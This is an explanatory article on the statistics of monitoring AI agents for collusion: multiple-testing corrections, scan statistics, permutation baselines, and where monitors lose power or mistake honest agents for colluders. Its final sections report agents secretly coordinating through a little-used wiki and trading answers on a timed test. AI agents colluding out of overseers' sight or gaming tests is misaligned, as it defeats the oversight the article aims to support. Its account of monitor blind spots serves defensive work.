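To allow for any dependence among the p-values, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. This sum comes from the worst case, in which an honest pair's p-value falls between (r − 1)q/m and rq/m only when the monitor raises exactly r flags. Each of these intervals has probability q/m and adds (q/m) × (1/r) to the false share. Over all values of r, the pair adds q/m times the sum instead of q/m.

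The sum is about ln m + 0.58, or 14.1 for the pairs. This makes the threshold for ten flags 14 times stricter, at 9.9 × 10⁻⁸, and raises the required z-score from 4.7 to 5.2. That is almost as high as the 5.3 that Bonferroni requires for a 5% family-wise rate, and with seven flags or fewer the required z-score is higher than Bonferroni's. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the dependence that produces the worst case as bizarre and rare in practice. On benchmark data, Kirsch and colleagues found that a procedure based on this correction often detected fewer item sets than their own method, which first checks whether there are more high-scoring sets than chance would produce.

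### Flagged groups that overlap

These corrections are based on the number of flags, but it is unclear how much each flag should count when one colluding pair can cause many of them. Suppose agents 17 and 402 collude, their pair has a z-score of 12, and everyone else is honest. The monitor scores a trio by adding its three pair scores and dividing by √3, so that the scores of honest trios again have a standard deviation of 1. A trio of 17, 402 and any honest agent then has an average score of 12/√3 ≈ 6.9, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 for trios. There are 1,198 such trios, and the monitor would flag about 940 of them.

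The same thing happens in other pattern searches. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* gives the example of being male, having prostate cancer and having a name that contains the letter G. The three occur together more often than they would if all were independent, but only because prostate cancer depends on being male. Any larger set that contains a real dependency is dependent too.

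Whether the 940 flags are false depends on which hypothesis the monitor is testing. They are all correct if it is "no two agents in this trio collude", but all false if it is "these three agents do not all collude with one another", since the third agent is innocent. The second hypothesis is the one that matters to the bystander, but a p-value calculated from a population in which nobody colludes can be used to test only the first. To test the second, the monitor would need to know how trios score when exactly two members collude. Without that, even the Bonferroni correction does not protect the bystanders.

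Counting the redundant trios as correct causes a different problem when the operator controls the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold becomes more lenient with every flag, and one colluding pair produces more than a thousand flags. At a 10% rate, the first flag among the trios requires a z-score of 6.2. The redundant trios lower the threshold to about 4.9, and the monitor flags about 1,190 trios that contain the colluding pair and about 130 in which nobody colludes. The false share is the intended 10%, but an investigator who reads the whole list finds only one colluding pair and about 130 innocent trios.

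The natural remedy is to report only minimal groups, meaning flagged groups that contain no smaller flagged group. If the monitor also tests pairs and flags agents 17 and 402, it can drop every trio that contains both. But doing this after the correction raises the share of false reports from 10% to over 99%, because it removes the 1,190 redundant flags and leaves the 130 false ones. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) makes the general point that filtering after the correction usually breaks the guarantee, and that the correction has to take the filter into account. Family-wise control doesn't have this problem, because removing flags from a list with no false ones cannot add a false one.

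*Setwise Hierarchical Variable Selection and the Generalized Linear Step-Up Procedure* (2026) defines the error rate in terms of minimal groups. If the procedure rejects the hypotheses for a small group and for a larger one that contains it, only the small group counts as a discovery. The redundant trios would therefore no longer lower the threshold for the other groups.

Even a list of minimal groups can misdescribe a conspiracy. A conspiracy of five can appear as ten separate pairs, which counts it ten times without fully describing it. The monitor may also flag a trio when the colluding pair inside it just misses its own threshold, which leaves an innocent third agent on the list. An additional test can check whether the third agent adds significant evidence beyond what the other two already show. Data-mining researchers use similar tests to remove superfluous items from a pattern.

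The operator can also count errors per agent, so that each innocent agent the monitor names is a false discovery. By this count, nearly all the discoveries from the flagged trios are false, because the 1,190 redundant trios each include a different bystander and only two of the named agents are guilty. To control this error directly, the monitor can give each agent a single p-value, for example the smallest p-value among its 1,199 pairs multiplied by 1,199. It then tests only 1,200 hypotheses of the form "this agent colludes with nobody". The Bonferroni threshold for a pair becomes 0.05 / (1,200 × 1,199), or a z-score of 5.4, slightly above the 5.3 needed when testing pairs. The penalty for arbitrary dependence falls from 14 to 7.7. An investigator who receives a list of names must still work out who colluded with whom.

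### What follows a flag

Benjamini and Hochberg consider family-wise control important when one wrong result is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. This applies to a monitor that halts the whole platform as soon as it flags any group. If each flag shuts off only the agents it names, five false flags do about five times as much damage as one, so the operator should care about the expected number of false flags. The Bonferroni correction works in both cases. At α = 5%, it keeps the expected number of false flags in a search at 0.05 or less.

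False discovery control is risky for automatic shutdowns because it allows more false alarms as more agents collude. Suppose 700 of the 1,200 agents collude, roughly the number that joined the Hugging Face attack, and the monitor catches all their 244,650 pairs. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold would fall to a z-score of 1.8, and the monitor would also flag about 17,000 pairs that aren't colluding. Each of the 500 honest agents would appear in about 44 of these pairs on average, so automatic shutdowns would stop nearly all the agents, even though false alarms would make up less than 7% of the flagged pairs.

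When nobody colludes, the two error rates are the same, because any flag makes the false share of flags 100%. A 10% false discovery rate then means a false flag in at most one search in ten. For a mostly honest population, this is a stricter standard than it sounds, and probably stricter than a team of reviewers needs. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their method for screening because too many false leads would burden follow-up, but a team with a fixed capacity can set the error rate by how many false cases it can read. If it can read 50 from each weekly search of all pairs, the per-group rate can be 50 / 719,400, which requires a z-score of only 3.8.

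The choice of threshold strongly affects how many colluding pairs the monitor catches. If the ten pairs in a conspiracy of five have an average z-score of 5.0, the monitor catches about 40% of them with the Bonferroni threshold, roughly 60% with Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, and about 88% with a threshold set by the reviewers' budget. With the budget-based threshold, only about 15% of the flags are correct, so a person has to read every case before anything happens to the agents.

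An operator can use both thresholds, sending pairs above 3.8 to reviewers and pausing agents automatically only above 5.3. But a 5% family-wise rate applies to a single search, so a monitor that repeats the search every day could pause honest agents on about 18 days a year. To prevent this, it can use a method designed for repeated testing, such as e-values, which are measures of evidence that can accumulate across tests.

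## Why the highest-scoring group looks guilty

The corrections so far assume that the monitor has a p-value for every candidate group. No computer could calculate one for each of the 1.6 × 10²⁴ groups of ten among 1,200 agents, so a practical monitor instead gives every agent a score, finds the set of agents with the highest combined score, and reports that set. This is called a group search, and the highest combined score is the scan statistic. The search can take a fraction of a second, but it returns a suspicious-looking group even when all 1,200 agents are honest.

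### Finding the best group

Suppose a probe gives each agent a z-score. For a group of k agents,

combined z-score = (sum of the members' scores) / √k

The sum of k independent honest scores has a standard deviation of √k, so dividing the sum by √k brings the standard deviation back to 1. An investigator who named the group in advance can therefore read the result like any other z-score.

If collusion raises each member's average score by μ, and the scores of a group's k members sum to X, the logarithm of the group's likelihood ratio is μX − kμ²/2. The best-fitting μ is X/k, which makes the logarithm X²/(2k), or half the square of the combined z-score. Picking the group with the highest positive z-score is therefore the same as picking the group with the largest likelihood ratio, a method statisticians call the generalised likelihood ratio.

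Epidemiologists use a version for counts, the spatial scan statistic that Kulldorff published in 1997, to look for clusters of disease. Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, gives its formula. Let C be the number of cases in a group of places and B the number expected there, let C′ and B′ be the same numbers for everywhere else, and let C_all and B_all be the totals. The score is

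C ln(C/B) + C′ ln(C′/B′) − C_all ln(C_all/B_all)

if C/B is above the overall ratio, and zero otherwise. For example, suppose a monitor expects each of 1,200 agents to delete one log entry a day, and the total is 1,200 as expected, but ten of the agents deleted 30 entries between them. Their score is 30 ln 3 + 1,170 ln(1,170/1,190) ≈ 13.1. The records are then about 500,000 times as probable if those ten have a raised rate as they are if everyone has the same rate.

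The monitor can find the best group of ten by sorting the agents by score and taking the top ten. If a group leaves out an agent that scores higher than one of its members, swapping the two raises the sum. To search every size, the monitor sorts the agents once and scores the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, so it checks 1,200 groups instead of 2¹²⁰⁰. The monitor in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* uses this shortcut.

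Kulldorff's score needs a different argument because places have different expected counts. Neill sorts places by their ratio of actual to expected cases. Suppose the best group contains place A but not place B, which has a higher ratio. A weighted mixture of the group without A and the group with B added can have the same expected count as the original group and at least as many cases, so it scores at least as high. Because the score is convex, a mixture never scores higher than the better of the two groups in it. Either dropping A or adding B therefore gives a score at least as high as the original, and repeating the step leads to a group with no gaps in the ranking. Neill estimated that checking every subset of 97 zip codes around Pittsburgh would take more than 10²⁰ years for one day of data, while the sorted search took about 0.04 seconds.

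Sorting agents by score finds the highest-scoring group only when the evidence consists of one score per agent. If the evidence comes from pairs, such as two agents sending similar messages, the highest-scoring group may not be made up of the agents that rank highest individually.

### The best group among 1,200 honest agents

Now give 1,200 honest agents independent scores from a bell curve. The highest score averages about 3.3 and the tenth-highest about 2.4, and the top ten add up to about 27.1. Their combined z-score is

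27.1 / √10 ≈ 8.6

For ten agents named in advance, a z-score of 8.6 would have a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

If the search allows any size, the best group consists of all agents above some cut-off c. Let Q(c) be the share of the bell curve above c, and φ(c) its height at c. About N × Q(c) agents score above c, and their scores add up to about N × φ(c), so their combined z-score is

√N × φ(c) / √Q(c)

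The group's score is highest at c ≈ 0.61, where it equals about 0.64 × √N. With 1,200 agents, the highest score is about 22, for a group of about 324 members. A group named in advance with that score would have a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁰⁷. With 30,000 honest agents, the best group would score about 110.

The search produced these scores by choosing the agents whose random errors happened to be high. If the operator scored the same ten honest agents on new, independent records, their combined z-score would average 0.

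The table compares the typical best score in an honest population with two thresholds for a 5% chance of a false alarm. One is the score that the best group actually exceeds in 5% of honest populations, and the other is the Bonferroni threshold.

| Groups searched | Typical best score | Exceeded in 5% of honest populations | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
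| Groups of five | 6.5 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Groups of ten | 8.6 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| Groups of any size | 22 | 23 | 40.7 |

The fast sorted search finds the same winner as a search through all the subsets, so its highest score has the same distribution and needs the same threshold. The correction therefore has to account for every group that could have won, including those the monitor never scored. A Bonferroni correction for only the 1,200 groups it did score requires a z-score of 3.9, and practically every honest population would exceed that, since the best group typically reaches 22.

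*Valid post-selection inference* (2013) proves a version of this for regression, where analysts often try many models and report one. For a guarantee to hold no matter how the analyst chose the model, it must cover every model the analyst could have chosen.

### Why 41 is too strict

For groups of ten, the Bonferroni threshold is about 1.1 too high. For all subsets, it is about 17 too high because the candidate groups overlap so much. Two groups of 324 agents that differ in one member share 323 members, and their scores have a correlation of 0.997. If one narrowly misses the threshold, the other almost certainly misses it too, yet the union bound adds their chances of crossing it in full.

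All 1.7 × 10³⁶¹ group scores are computed from the same 1,200 agent scores, which limits how high they can go. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no group's combined z-score can exceed the square root of the sum of all the agents' squared scores. That sum averages 1,200 in an honest population, so the ceiling is about 34.6. For a group to reach 40.7, the sum would have to be at least 1,656, more than nine standard deviations above its average. Scheffé's method, a classical correction that covers every possible weighted sum of the scores, uses this ceiling and gives a threshold of about 35.8. *Valid post-selection inference* uses the same method to show that a search through exponentially many comparisons raises the threshold to at most roughly the square root of the number of dimensions.

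*On combinatorial testing problems* (Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues, 2010) uses an inequality that gives a tighter threshold. When the agents are honest and their scores independent, the chance that the highest combined z-score exceeds its own average by t or more is at most e^(−t²/2), however many groups there are. Setting this bound to 5% gives t ≈ 2.45, so a threshold of 22 + 2.45, or about 24.5, keeps the chance of a false alarm to about 5% at most when searching all subsets. The average of 22 still has to come from a calculation like the one above or from simulated honest populations. The paper also describes chaining, a way to bound this average by gathering similar groups into clusters and counting the clusters instead of the groups.

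Even with the right threshold, a search over every group size is poor at finding small colluding groups. If five agents collude and each has an average score of 3.6, their combined z-score is about 8, well below the 22 that the best honest group reaches. Neill warns that a search without a penalty for size favours groups of about half the population, because those are the most numerous. In the example, the highest-scoring group has about 27% of the agents, since adding more would bring in scores too low to help. An operator can fix this by judging each size separately, for example by dividing the error budget among group sizes. The five colluding agents then need to beat a threshold of 7.3 or slightly more.

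Neill's experiments show that searching too widely can reduce detection. He added 2,000 simulated outbreaks to real emergency-department records and allowed one false alarm a month. The fast search over all subsets of zip codes detected 70.8% of the outbreaks, while the older method of searching only circular areas detected 79.3%. When he restricted the fast search to subsets of small neighbourhoods, it detected over 90%.

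### Five ways to pool the evidence

Picking the highest-scoring group is one way to test whether any agents collude. A monitor can also look at the highest score of any single agent, add up all the agents' scores, average the likelihood ratios of all the groups, or count how many agents score above a cut-off. Which test works best depends mostly on how many agents collude.

Suppose k of the 1,200 agents collude, and collusion raises each colluder's average score by μ standard deviations. For k = 5 and k = 700, the table gives the approximate μ at which a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the collusion 90% of the time.

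| Test | Shift needed, 5 colluders | Shift needed, 700 colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Group named in advance | 1.3 | 0.11 |
| Highest single score | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Best group of the right size | 3.4 | 0.16 |
| Best group of any size | 8 | 0.19 |
| Sum of all scores | 20 | 0.14 |

The sum of all 1,200 scores is almost useless against five conspirators. They add only 5μ to it, while random errors, nearly all from the 1,195 honest agents, give it a standard deviation of √1,200 ≈ 35. Against 700 conspirators, the sum is the best of the four searches, although it is the simplest. Each conspirator looks almost normal, but together they raise the total by 700μ. The highest single score fails here because it leaves out the other 1,199 agents.

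The number of extra observations needed when the group's members are unknown also depends on the group's size. The strength of the evidence grows with the square root of the number of observations, so a search for five unknown agents needs about (3.4/1.3)² ≈ 7 times as many observations as a test of five named ones. For 700 agents the factor is only about 1.7, because the sum can be computed without knowing who they are.

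Averaging uses the likelihood ratio of every group of size k:

L = average over all groups of e^(μX − kμ²/2)

where X is again the sum of the group's scores. Addario-Berry and colleagues show that flagging the population when L exceeds 1 gives the lowest possible sum of the two error rates, the chance of a false alarm and the average chance of missing a colluding group. This assumes that μ and k are known and that every group of size k is equally likely to collude. The average can be computed without listing the groups, by adding one agent at a time and updating running totals for groups of one, two, three and so on.

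With five colluders, the average contains 2.1 × 10¹³ terms, so the real group's ratio must be enormous to affect it noticeably. When the real group's scores are typical, its term is e^(5μ²/2) / (2.1 × 10¹³), which reaches 1 when μ is about 3.5. When μ is that large, the average depends mainly on the highest-scoring groups and behaves much like the maximum. With 700 colluders, the real group shares hundreds of members with almost every other candidate, so most of the ratios rise together and the average behaves much like the sum.

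The average can also do better than the maximum when the candidates are stretches of a time series. *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (2011) shows that the plain scan, which uses the maximum, is far from optimal because its detection threshold is the same for signals of any length. There are so many short stretches that their highest score sets the threshold for the long ones as well.

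Higher criticism, the remaining method, goes back to a story by the statistician John Tukey, which Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's statistic measures how far such a count lies above what chance would produce:

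√N × (share of agents with a p-value of α or less − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Donoho and Jin compute this for a range of α and keep the highest value. If five agents have an average score of 3.6, a cut-off of α = 5% hardly reveals them. They add fewer than five agents to an expected 60, an excess of 0.6 standard deviations. At α = 0.1% they add about 3.5 to an expected 1.2, an excess of 3.2 standard deviations. For 700 agents with an average score of 0.3, the excess instead grows with α, from 1.0 standard deviation at 0.1% to 3.6 at 5% and 4.8 at 50%.

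The most informative cut-off is often higher than the colluders' own average score. Suppose 20 agents collude with an average score of 2. About ten of them score above 2, along with about 27 honest agents, and the excess is 1.8 standard deviations. Raising the cut-off to 3 leaves only about three colluders but fewer than two honest agents, and the excess rises to 2.5 standard deviations.

Higher criticism is the highest of many values, so it needs a higher threshold than a single count does. Walther (2011), in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, found that a standard approximation for setting this threshold is unreliable. For 1,000 scores, a threshold meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 20% of the time.

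### The limits of detection

Donoho and Jin found that in very large populations, the highest single score does as well as any test when fewer than about N^(1/4) of N agents collude. Between N^(1/4) and √N, higher criticism can detect weaker collusion than the highest score can. Taken literally for 1,200 agents, these boundaries are about 6 and 35. Below √N, Fisher's method, which pools all the p-values into one sum, fails to detect collusion unless the individual scores are very high. Donoho and Jin also found that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is no better than the highest single score at detecting whether anyone colludes.

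These results are only a rough guide for real populations. For five colluders among 1,200, the theoretical limit is a shift of about 2.0, but a test based on the highest single score needs a shift of 3.6 for 90% power. Walther simulated higher criticism and another method, both optimal in theory, and found that both often had low power even with a million scores. The difference between the two was larger than the benefit of going from 10,000 scores to a million. Higher criticism did better when very few scores were raised, and the other method did better when more were. A weighted average of likelihood ratios did about as well as the better of the two throughout. Walther recommends comparing such methods by simulation.

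Addario-Berry and colleagues derive limits that hold at any population size. Their argument uses Z, the number of members shared by two candidate groups drawn at random. In an honest population, the average likelihood ratio L has a mean of 1 and a variance one less than the average of e^(μ²Z). If the variance is small, L stays close to 1, and the records of a population with a colluding group look so much like those of an honest one that no test can reliably tell them apart. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) gives alternative proofs of several of these limits, some by working out the distribution of Z more explicitly.

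For groups of k among N agents, the argument shows that the two error rates must add up to at least δ whenever

μ ≤ √( ln(1 + N × ln(1 + 4(1 − δ)²) / k²) )

A test with a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power has δ = 0.15. No such test exists for five colluders if the shift is below about 2.0, or for 700 colluders if it is below about 0.06. The best entries in the table are 3.4 and 0.14, so better tests could exist, but Addario-Berry and colleagues warn that the bounds of 2.0 and 0.06 are not the sharpest possible.

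The formula depends on k²/N, the average number of members shared by two random groups of k agents. Among 1,200 agents, two groups of five share 0.02 members on average, while two groups of 700 share 408. When k is well below √N, which is about 35 here, the required shift falls only slowly as the conspiracy grows. When k is well above 35, the shift falls in proportion to 1/k, so doubling the number of conspirators halves the evidence needed against each.

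The size of the shift a search can detect also depends on which groups are plausible. Addario-Berry and colleagues consider a network in which one corrupted node interacts slightly differently with everyone else. In a population of 1,200 agents, this would raise all 1,199 of that agent's pair scores. There are only 1,200 such patterns, so a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations in each pair would be enough for 90% power. This figure depends on the pair scores being independent. An honest agent with an unusual writing style could also produce the same pattern.

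### Detecting collusion without identifying the colluders

Suppose 700 agents collude and each has an average score of 0.3. The sum of all the scores has a z-score of about 6, which is overwhelming evidence that something is wrong. But each score is only weak evidence about the agent it belongs to. If the monitor names the 700 highest-scoring agents, about 442 of them will be colluding and 258 will be honest. Picking 700 agents at random would catch about 408 colluding agents. The operator could reasonably tighten controls on the whole platform, but would have little reason to treat the named agents differently from the rest.

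Small groups are easier to identify, but identifying one still takes more evidence than detecting that it exists. When five colluders have an average score of 3.6, a monitor that checks only the highest score detects collusion 90% of the time. But the five highest-scoring agents include one or two honest ones on average, and they are exactly the five colluders in only about one search in eight. To identify all five correctly 90% of the time, the monitor would need their average score to be about 5.4, which would take more than twice as many observations. Donoho and Jin find the same gap in their theory, where some collusion is strong enough to detect but too weak for anyone to tell which scores it raised.

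In *Quantifying and Reducing Bias in Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Structured Anomalies*, Chitra, Ding and colleagues (2020) study the suspects that a scan returns. The same maximisation produces the test score and the group of suspects, but it can be a good test and still return the wrong group. They prove that a search over all subsets returns too large a group on average, and that this error persists as the population grows if the colluders make up a fixed share of it, below half. In the example of 1,200 agents, a search over all sizes can detect five colluders if their average score is about 8, but the group it returns has about 290 members, of whom about 285 are honest.

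Whether this happens seems to depend on how many larger candidate groups contain the real one. A time interval can be extended in relatively few ways, and scans over intervals estimate the length of an anomaly well. There are exponentially many ways to add agents to a group, and some of them will add agents whose scores are high by chance. Chitra and colleagues instead model the scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one for normal data and one for anomalous data. They prove that this method's average error in estimating the group's size, as a share of the population, shrinks to zero as the population grows, whatever kinds of group the search allows.

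## Building an honest baseline for a group search

The thresholds for the highest-scoring group came from formulas that assume bell-shaped scores and independent agents. Real records rarely meet both conditions, and *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* notes that no exact formula for the maximum is known outside the simplest cases. The usual remedy is to obtain data in which nobody colludes, run the whole search on it, and write down the highest score. Repeating this B times gives B honest maxima. If b of them are at least as high as the maximum in the real records, the p-value is

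p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

For example, if 12 of 999 honest maxima are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 13 / 1,000 = 0.013. When nobody colludes, the real maximum comes from the same distribution as the honest ones, so it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking and has a 1.3% chance of landing in the top 13.

The monitor no longer has to count the candidate groups, because a wider search raises the honest maxima too. But it must run exactly the same search every time. If an analyst adds another delay or a larger group size after seeing the results, the honest searches must include it too.

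### Shuffling the records

Westfall and Young published the best-known version of this method in 1993. It makes honest data by shuffling the real records, and Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, sets it out as an algorithm. Suppose a monitor scores each pair of agents by the number of minutes in which both of them acted during the past month. The steps are then:

1. Score all 719,400 pairs on the real records.
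2. Put each agent's days in a random order, leaving the log of each day intact, and score all the pairs again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are 999 shuffled sets of scores, and take the maximum of each set, including the real one.
4. Set the threshold at the value that 95% of the 1,000 maxima do not exceed, and flag every real pair above it.
5. Delete the flagged pairs from all 1,000 sets and repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new pair passes.

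Shuffling breaks up any coordination, because the monitor now compares agent 17's Monday with agent 402's Thursday. Within each set, all the pairs must use the same shuffled records, so that scores that tend to rise together before the shuffle still do afterward. For example, if agent 17 works long days, its 1,199 pairs tend to score high together. Scores that rise and fall together usually have a lower maximum than the same number of independent scores, so the threshold can be lower than Bonferroni's.

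The proof that this controls the family-wise error rate resembles the one for Holm's method. The honest pairs' maximum in the real records ranks like any other draw among their shuffled maxima, so with a probability of at least 95% it is no higher than the 95% point of those maxima. The actual threshold is at least as high as that point because it comes from all pairs, honest and colluding. So when the honest pairs' maximum is no higher than that point, the first round flags only colluding pairs, and the same argument applies to every later round.

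Hemerik demonstrates the method on five car models, testing whether fuel economy is correlated with any of ten other features. Five cars can be put in 120 orders. At a 10% family-wise rate, the threshold is a correlation of 0.931 in either direction, and two features exceed it. Separate permutation tests give a smallest p-value of 1/60. Bonferroni multiplies this by ten, giving 1/6, which is above 10%, so it flags nothing. On a larger data set, Holm's method makes 53 discoveries and the permutation method makes 74. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) compares the method's threshold with the best one that could be chosen if the true honest distribution were known, and finds conditions under which the two agree in large samples.

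The guarantee holds only if shuffling would not change the statistical behaviour of honest records. The set of allowed shuffles must also be complete, meaning that undoing a shuffle or performing two in a row gives another allowed shuffle. An operator who permits only shuffles that move every day to a new date breaks this rule, because a shuffle followed by its reverse leaves every day in place, which is not an allowed shuffle. Hemerik warns that such a test can be far too strict or far too lenient. The operator can safely draw shuffles at random from a complete set.

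Shuffling is no use when the evidence is a single score for each agent. Shuffling the scores among 1,200 agents doesn't change the ten highest scores, so the best group of ten gets the same score every time.

### How many shuffles a test needs

With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). A Bonferroni correction over all 719,400 pairs requires a p-value of 7.0 × 10⁻⁸, so each pair needs at least

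719,400 / 0.05 − 1 = 14,387,999 shuffles

Testing each pair separately would require so many shuffles that a computer scoring a million pairs a second would take about four months. A single test of the highest pair score can reach the 5% significance level with only 19 shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/20, but the result depends heavily on which 19 shuffles are drawn. With 999 shuffles the result is much more stable, and the same computer would finish in about 12 minutes.

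Some software leaves out the "+ 1" and returns a p-value of zero when no shuffle reaches the real score. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) calls this especially worrying in multiple testing, because a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction. With 1,000 shuffles, an honest pair has about one chance in 1,001 of beating all of its shuffled scores. About 719 of the 719,400 honest pairs would therefore get a p-value of zero, and a Bonferroni correction would still flag them all. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), counting the real data as one of the shuffles gives the correct formula.

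The monitor can often stop simulating early. *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) gives the example of a search for crime clusters with 1,000 planned simulations and a 5% significance threshold. Once 50 simulated maxima have reached the observed one, the final p-value must be above 5%, and on a typical honest day this happens after about 100 simulations. Stopping early to declare a discovery takes more care, because even if the true p-value were exactly 5%, there would be a 21% chance that none of the first 30 simulated maxima reached the observed one.

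### What a shuffle has to preserve

A shuffle should remove coordination between agents and leave the rest of their behaviour unchanged. Suppose every honest agent works the same eight-hour shift and acts in 48 of its 480 minutes, chosen at random. Two such agents act in the same minute about 4.8 times a day, or 48 times in ten days. If the shuffle scatters their actions over all 24 hours, the expected number of matches over ten days falls to 16, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. An average honest pair would then be about eight standard deviations above the baseline, and the monitor would flag most of the population. The shuffle also has to preserve each agent's number of actions, or the busiest agents will seem to coordinate with everybody.

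Shuffling whole days avoids both errors. *A protocol for assessing bias and robustness of social network metrics* does this with GPS tracks of wild animals. It keeps each animal's daily tracks intact and shuffles their dates, which leaves the animal's movements and home range unchanged but randomises which other animals it meets.

But shuffling each agent's days separates agents from the tasks they shared. If agents 17 and 402 repaired the same outage on Tuesday, their honest overlap disappears from the shuffled records, and their real score looks suspicious by comparison. The operator can instead shuffle an agent's days only among those when it had the same kind of task. This leaves fewer possible orders, and the operator can't shuffle an agent with only one day of each kind at all. It also doesn't help when agents are alike for reasons missing from the records.

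*Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data* (Farine and Carter, 2021) describes a similar dilemma. Shuffling the raw observations can correct for biases of time and place, but it compares the data with a population in which animals associate at random. Keeping the finished network fixed and shuffling the animals' labels, such as their sex, allows for regular companions, but it only works when biases of time and place have not shaped the network. Both kinds of test produce many errors when the shuffle does not match the hypothesis. For a collusion monitor, showing that agents do not associate at random is weak evidence of collusion, because honest agents have regular partners too.

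The Quadratic Assignment Procedure shuffles labels in this way to compare two relations among the same agents. Suppose one table lists how many private messages each pair exchanged, and another lists how similar their bids were. The procedure measures the correlation between the tables, reassigns the agents' names at random in one of them, and measures it again. When a name moves, its whole row and column move with it. *Structure matters* explains that this preserves the dependencies within each table. An agent whose bids resemble everyone's keeps that pattern under its new name. Shuffling the 719,400 entries separately would break up the pattern and make chance correlations look rarer than they are. The procedure gives one answer for the whole population and does not identify a group. It can also find a correlation without collusion if shared tasks lead agents to message each other and bid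 alike.

### The agents on the German wiki

A study of a real incident shows how a permutation test can go wrong. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a little-used German wiki about programming, as their own message board for about two months. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents traded answers on a timed test. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, documented the episode in September 2026, quoted many of the agents' posts, and released the wiki's logs.

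Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, used those logs to count pairs of edits that two different agents made to the same page within 24 hours. He then shuffled the agents' names across the edits 2,000 times and recounted after each shuffle. If agents coordinated by editing pages together, the real count should be higher than the shuffled counts.

His first run seemed to confirm this, with a p-value of about 0.0005, but the result came from a programming error. The program had reused code written for drawing a network, which kept only the pairs whose true authors differed. He could spot the error because all 2,286,667 candidate pairs were by different agents, the highest count possible. Any shuffle gives some of those pairs the same author, so almost any set of logs would have produced the same p-value of 1/2,001, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles allow.

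In the corrected test, Murtuza chose the pairs without looking at which agents had made the edits. He left out agents with fewer than five edits. He also left out eight general pages, such as the front page, which nearly every visitor edits. Including those pages would have raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. Different agents made the two edits in 24,052 of the 27,162 pairs (88.6%). This was significantly fewer than in the shuffled data, so agents tended to follow their own edits. The two-sided p-value was about 0.001, again the lowest the test could return. The direction of the result was the same whether Murtuza required a minimum of one, three, five or ten edits per agent.

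Yet the agents did coordinate. Murtuza classified 4,320 edits, nearly a third of those he studied, as messages relaying information to other agents, and the Nightingale report quotes such messages at length. The co-editing count largely missed this because it counts pairs of edits to the same page. If one agent saves a page ten times in a day, the count includes 45 pairs in which both edits are by that agent. It also leaves out any agent that reads an answer on the page and uses it without editing.

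The count of cross-agent pairs also could barely have risen above chance. The test covered 606 agents and 6,467 edits. If every agent had edited equally often, a random shuffle would make about 99.85% of the pairs cross-agent and leave about 41 same-agent pairs. Even perfect coordination could therefore have added at most about 41 cross-agent pairs, while ordinary editing sessions produced 3,110 same-agent pairs. Murtuza warns that his test has limited power with so many agents of similar size, and suggests the Quadratic Assignment Procedure as a stronger alternative.

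The study's shuffle kept each agent's number of edits but split up its sessions, so the test would have flagged honest editors too. A more relevant test might count how often one agent's posted answer appears in another agent's later work, and compare that count with shuffles that keep sessions whole. The study is a single-author preprint about one incident, and its percentages are less certain than the error in the first run, which follows from the arithmetic alone.

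### Simulating honest agents

Sometimes every way of shuffling the data destroys structure that the baseline needs. *A Bayesian shared-frailty spatial scan statistic model for time-to-event data* (2022) rejects random relabelling because it would destroy the correlation between neighbouring places. Instead, it fits a statistical model of how places differ when there is no cluster, draws new data sets from the model, and searches each one for its highest-scoring cluster. A collusion monitor could do the same with a model of how honest agents behave.

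*Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) explains that the simulation for Kulldorff's scan statistic keeps the total number of cases fixed and distributes them at random according to the expected counts. A busy day for the whole platform therefore does not look like a cluster. In the earlier example, ten agents deleted 30 log entries where ten were expected, for a score of 13.1. But if the monitor distributes that day's 1,200 deletions at random among 1,200 honest agents, the ten with the most deletions have about 45 between them and score about 33, so a search for the highest-scoring group of ten would pass over the original ten.

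This baseline is only valid if the model reproduces the features of honest behaviour that affect the maximum. Suppose honest agents delete entries in bursts of five. The total is still 1,200, an average of one per agent, but the deletions now come in 240 bursts. The top ten agents together would have about 107 deletions, with a score of about 160. A monitor that simulated independent deletions would raise a false alarm practically every day. The model also has to include busy hours, differences in activity between agents, and tasks that cause several agents to delete entries together.

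*An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection* describes a check that calculates a p-value from 100 simulated data sets for every day without an outbreak, then counts the days with a p-value below 0.05. If the simulation is realistic, about 5% of days should fall below that threshold. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* reports that Neill found simulated p-values misleading on three medical data sets, where only a much stricter cut-off kept false alarms to an acceptable level. Fitting a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for maxima, did not solve the problem because the curve is fitted to the same unrealistic data, though it can reduce the number of simulations needed, in some cases to a tenth.

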